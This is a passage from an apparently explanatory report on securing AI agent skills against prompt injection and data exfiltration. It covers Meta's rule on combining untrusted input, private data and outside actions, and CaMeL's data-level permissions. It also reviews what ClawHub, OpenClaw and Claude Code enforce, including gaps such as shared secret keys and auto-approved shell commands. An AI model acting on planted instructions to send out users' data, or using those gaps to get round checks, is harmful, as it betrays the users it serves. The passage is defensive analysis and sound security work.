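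The rule would permit some combinations that SkillReact flags. A skill that reads private files and a skill that posts to a fixed service together give an agent B and C, which the rule allows as long as nothing untrusted enters the session. That is hard to ensure if the network skill also fetches web pages or if the files include documents from strangers. The rule is broader than Willison's in that C includes changing things as well as communicating. An agent that downloads and runs a program on its owner's computer would usually have all three properties, but in a sandbox with no private data it would have only A and C.

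An agent can also switch configurations during a session. It might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any planted instructions would still be in its context, but it could not send out what it read. The switch has to be one-way, because restoring communication would let the agent send out the internal data.

Meta does not offer the rule as a full defense. The rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and a user may approve a warning blindly. Agents that run in the background are a particular problem because human approval may be disruptive or ineffective.

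### Permissions attached to data

A finer method is to attach permissions to the data instead of the skill or the session. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that does this. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns values to the program, so an instruction planted in that content can alter a value but can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before each tool call.

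Wang and colleagues describe a related method in which each value carries a budget of permitted operations. When an agent combines two values, the result keeps only the operations that both allow. Suppose the user may view and save the text of a contract but not send it, and may view, save and send a message template. The user can view and save a message that contains both, but the software refuses to send it. Adding a skill, by contrast, can expand what the agent is able to do.

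Someone has to write the rules, though, and make exceptions, for instance so that the user can send the contract to a lawyer. A model may also carry information from anything it has read into anything it writes, so a cautious system would have to restrict all of the model's output after it reads one private file. CaMeL reduces this problem by keeping the planning model away from the content, but this makes it difficult to handle requests such as "do what this email asks", where the steps depend on the content.

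Researchers have since developed similar controls for skills. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) surveys several, including VIGIL, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, their inputs and the flow of values between them. The paper's own system, ClosureBound, verifies that the code in use, including its dependencies, is the code the user approved. That would catch changes made after a check at installation.

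### What ClawHub, OpenClaw and Claude Code enforce

ClawHub audits each release of a skill separately. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the registry's guide for users, the audits now combine SkillSpector, ClawScan and Tencent's A.I.G scanner. Each release gets a status, such as "Pass", "Review" or "Malicious", and a risk level that reflects how much power the skill has when used as intended. The main criterion is whether a skill's contents match what a user would expect from its description. A file reader and a network skill can each meet that criterion, and the guide describes no check of a new skill against those a user already has.

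According to the OpenClaw agent's *Skills* documentation, an operator can keep skills apart by giving each agent its own list of permitted skills, for example with file readers in one agent and network skills in another. Agents have no such restriction by default. The documentation describes the list as "not a host shell authorization boundary", so an agent with a shell could still read other files or use the network unless the operator restricts the shell as well.

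OpenClaw's handling of secrets creates another connection between skills. If a user has configured a key for one skill, OpenClaw keeps it in the host process's environment for the whole run, so another skill's script may be able to read it. OpenClaw does not pass these keys into a sandbox.

Operators can also have OpenClaw run their own command before each installation or update. If the command does not return a valid decision, the installation stops. An operator could use this to run a check like SkillReact's, which would then cover updates too.

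Claude Code relies on the user's permission settings. Gandhi and colleagues point out that if a user has chosen to always allow a shell command, a skill can have the agent run it without another prompt. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), as of April 2026 Claude Code isolated files and network access only if the user turned isolation on. Without it, a skill's bundled script can run with the user's privileges.
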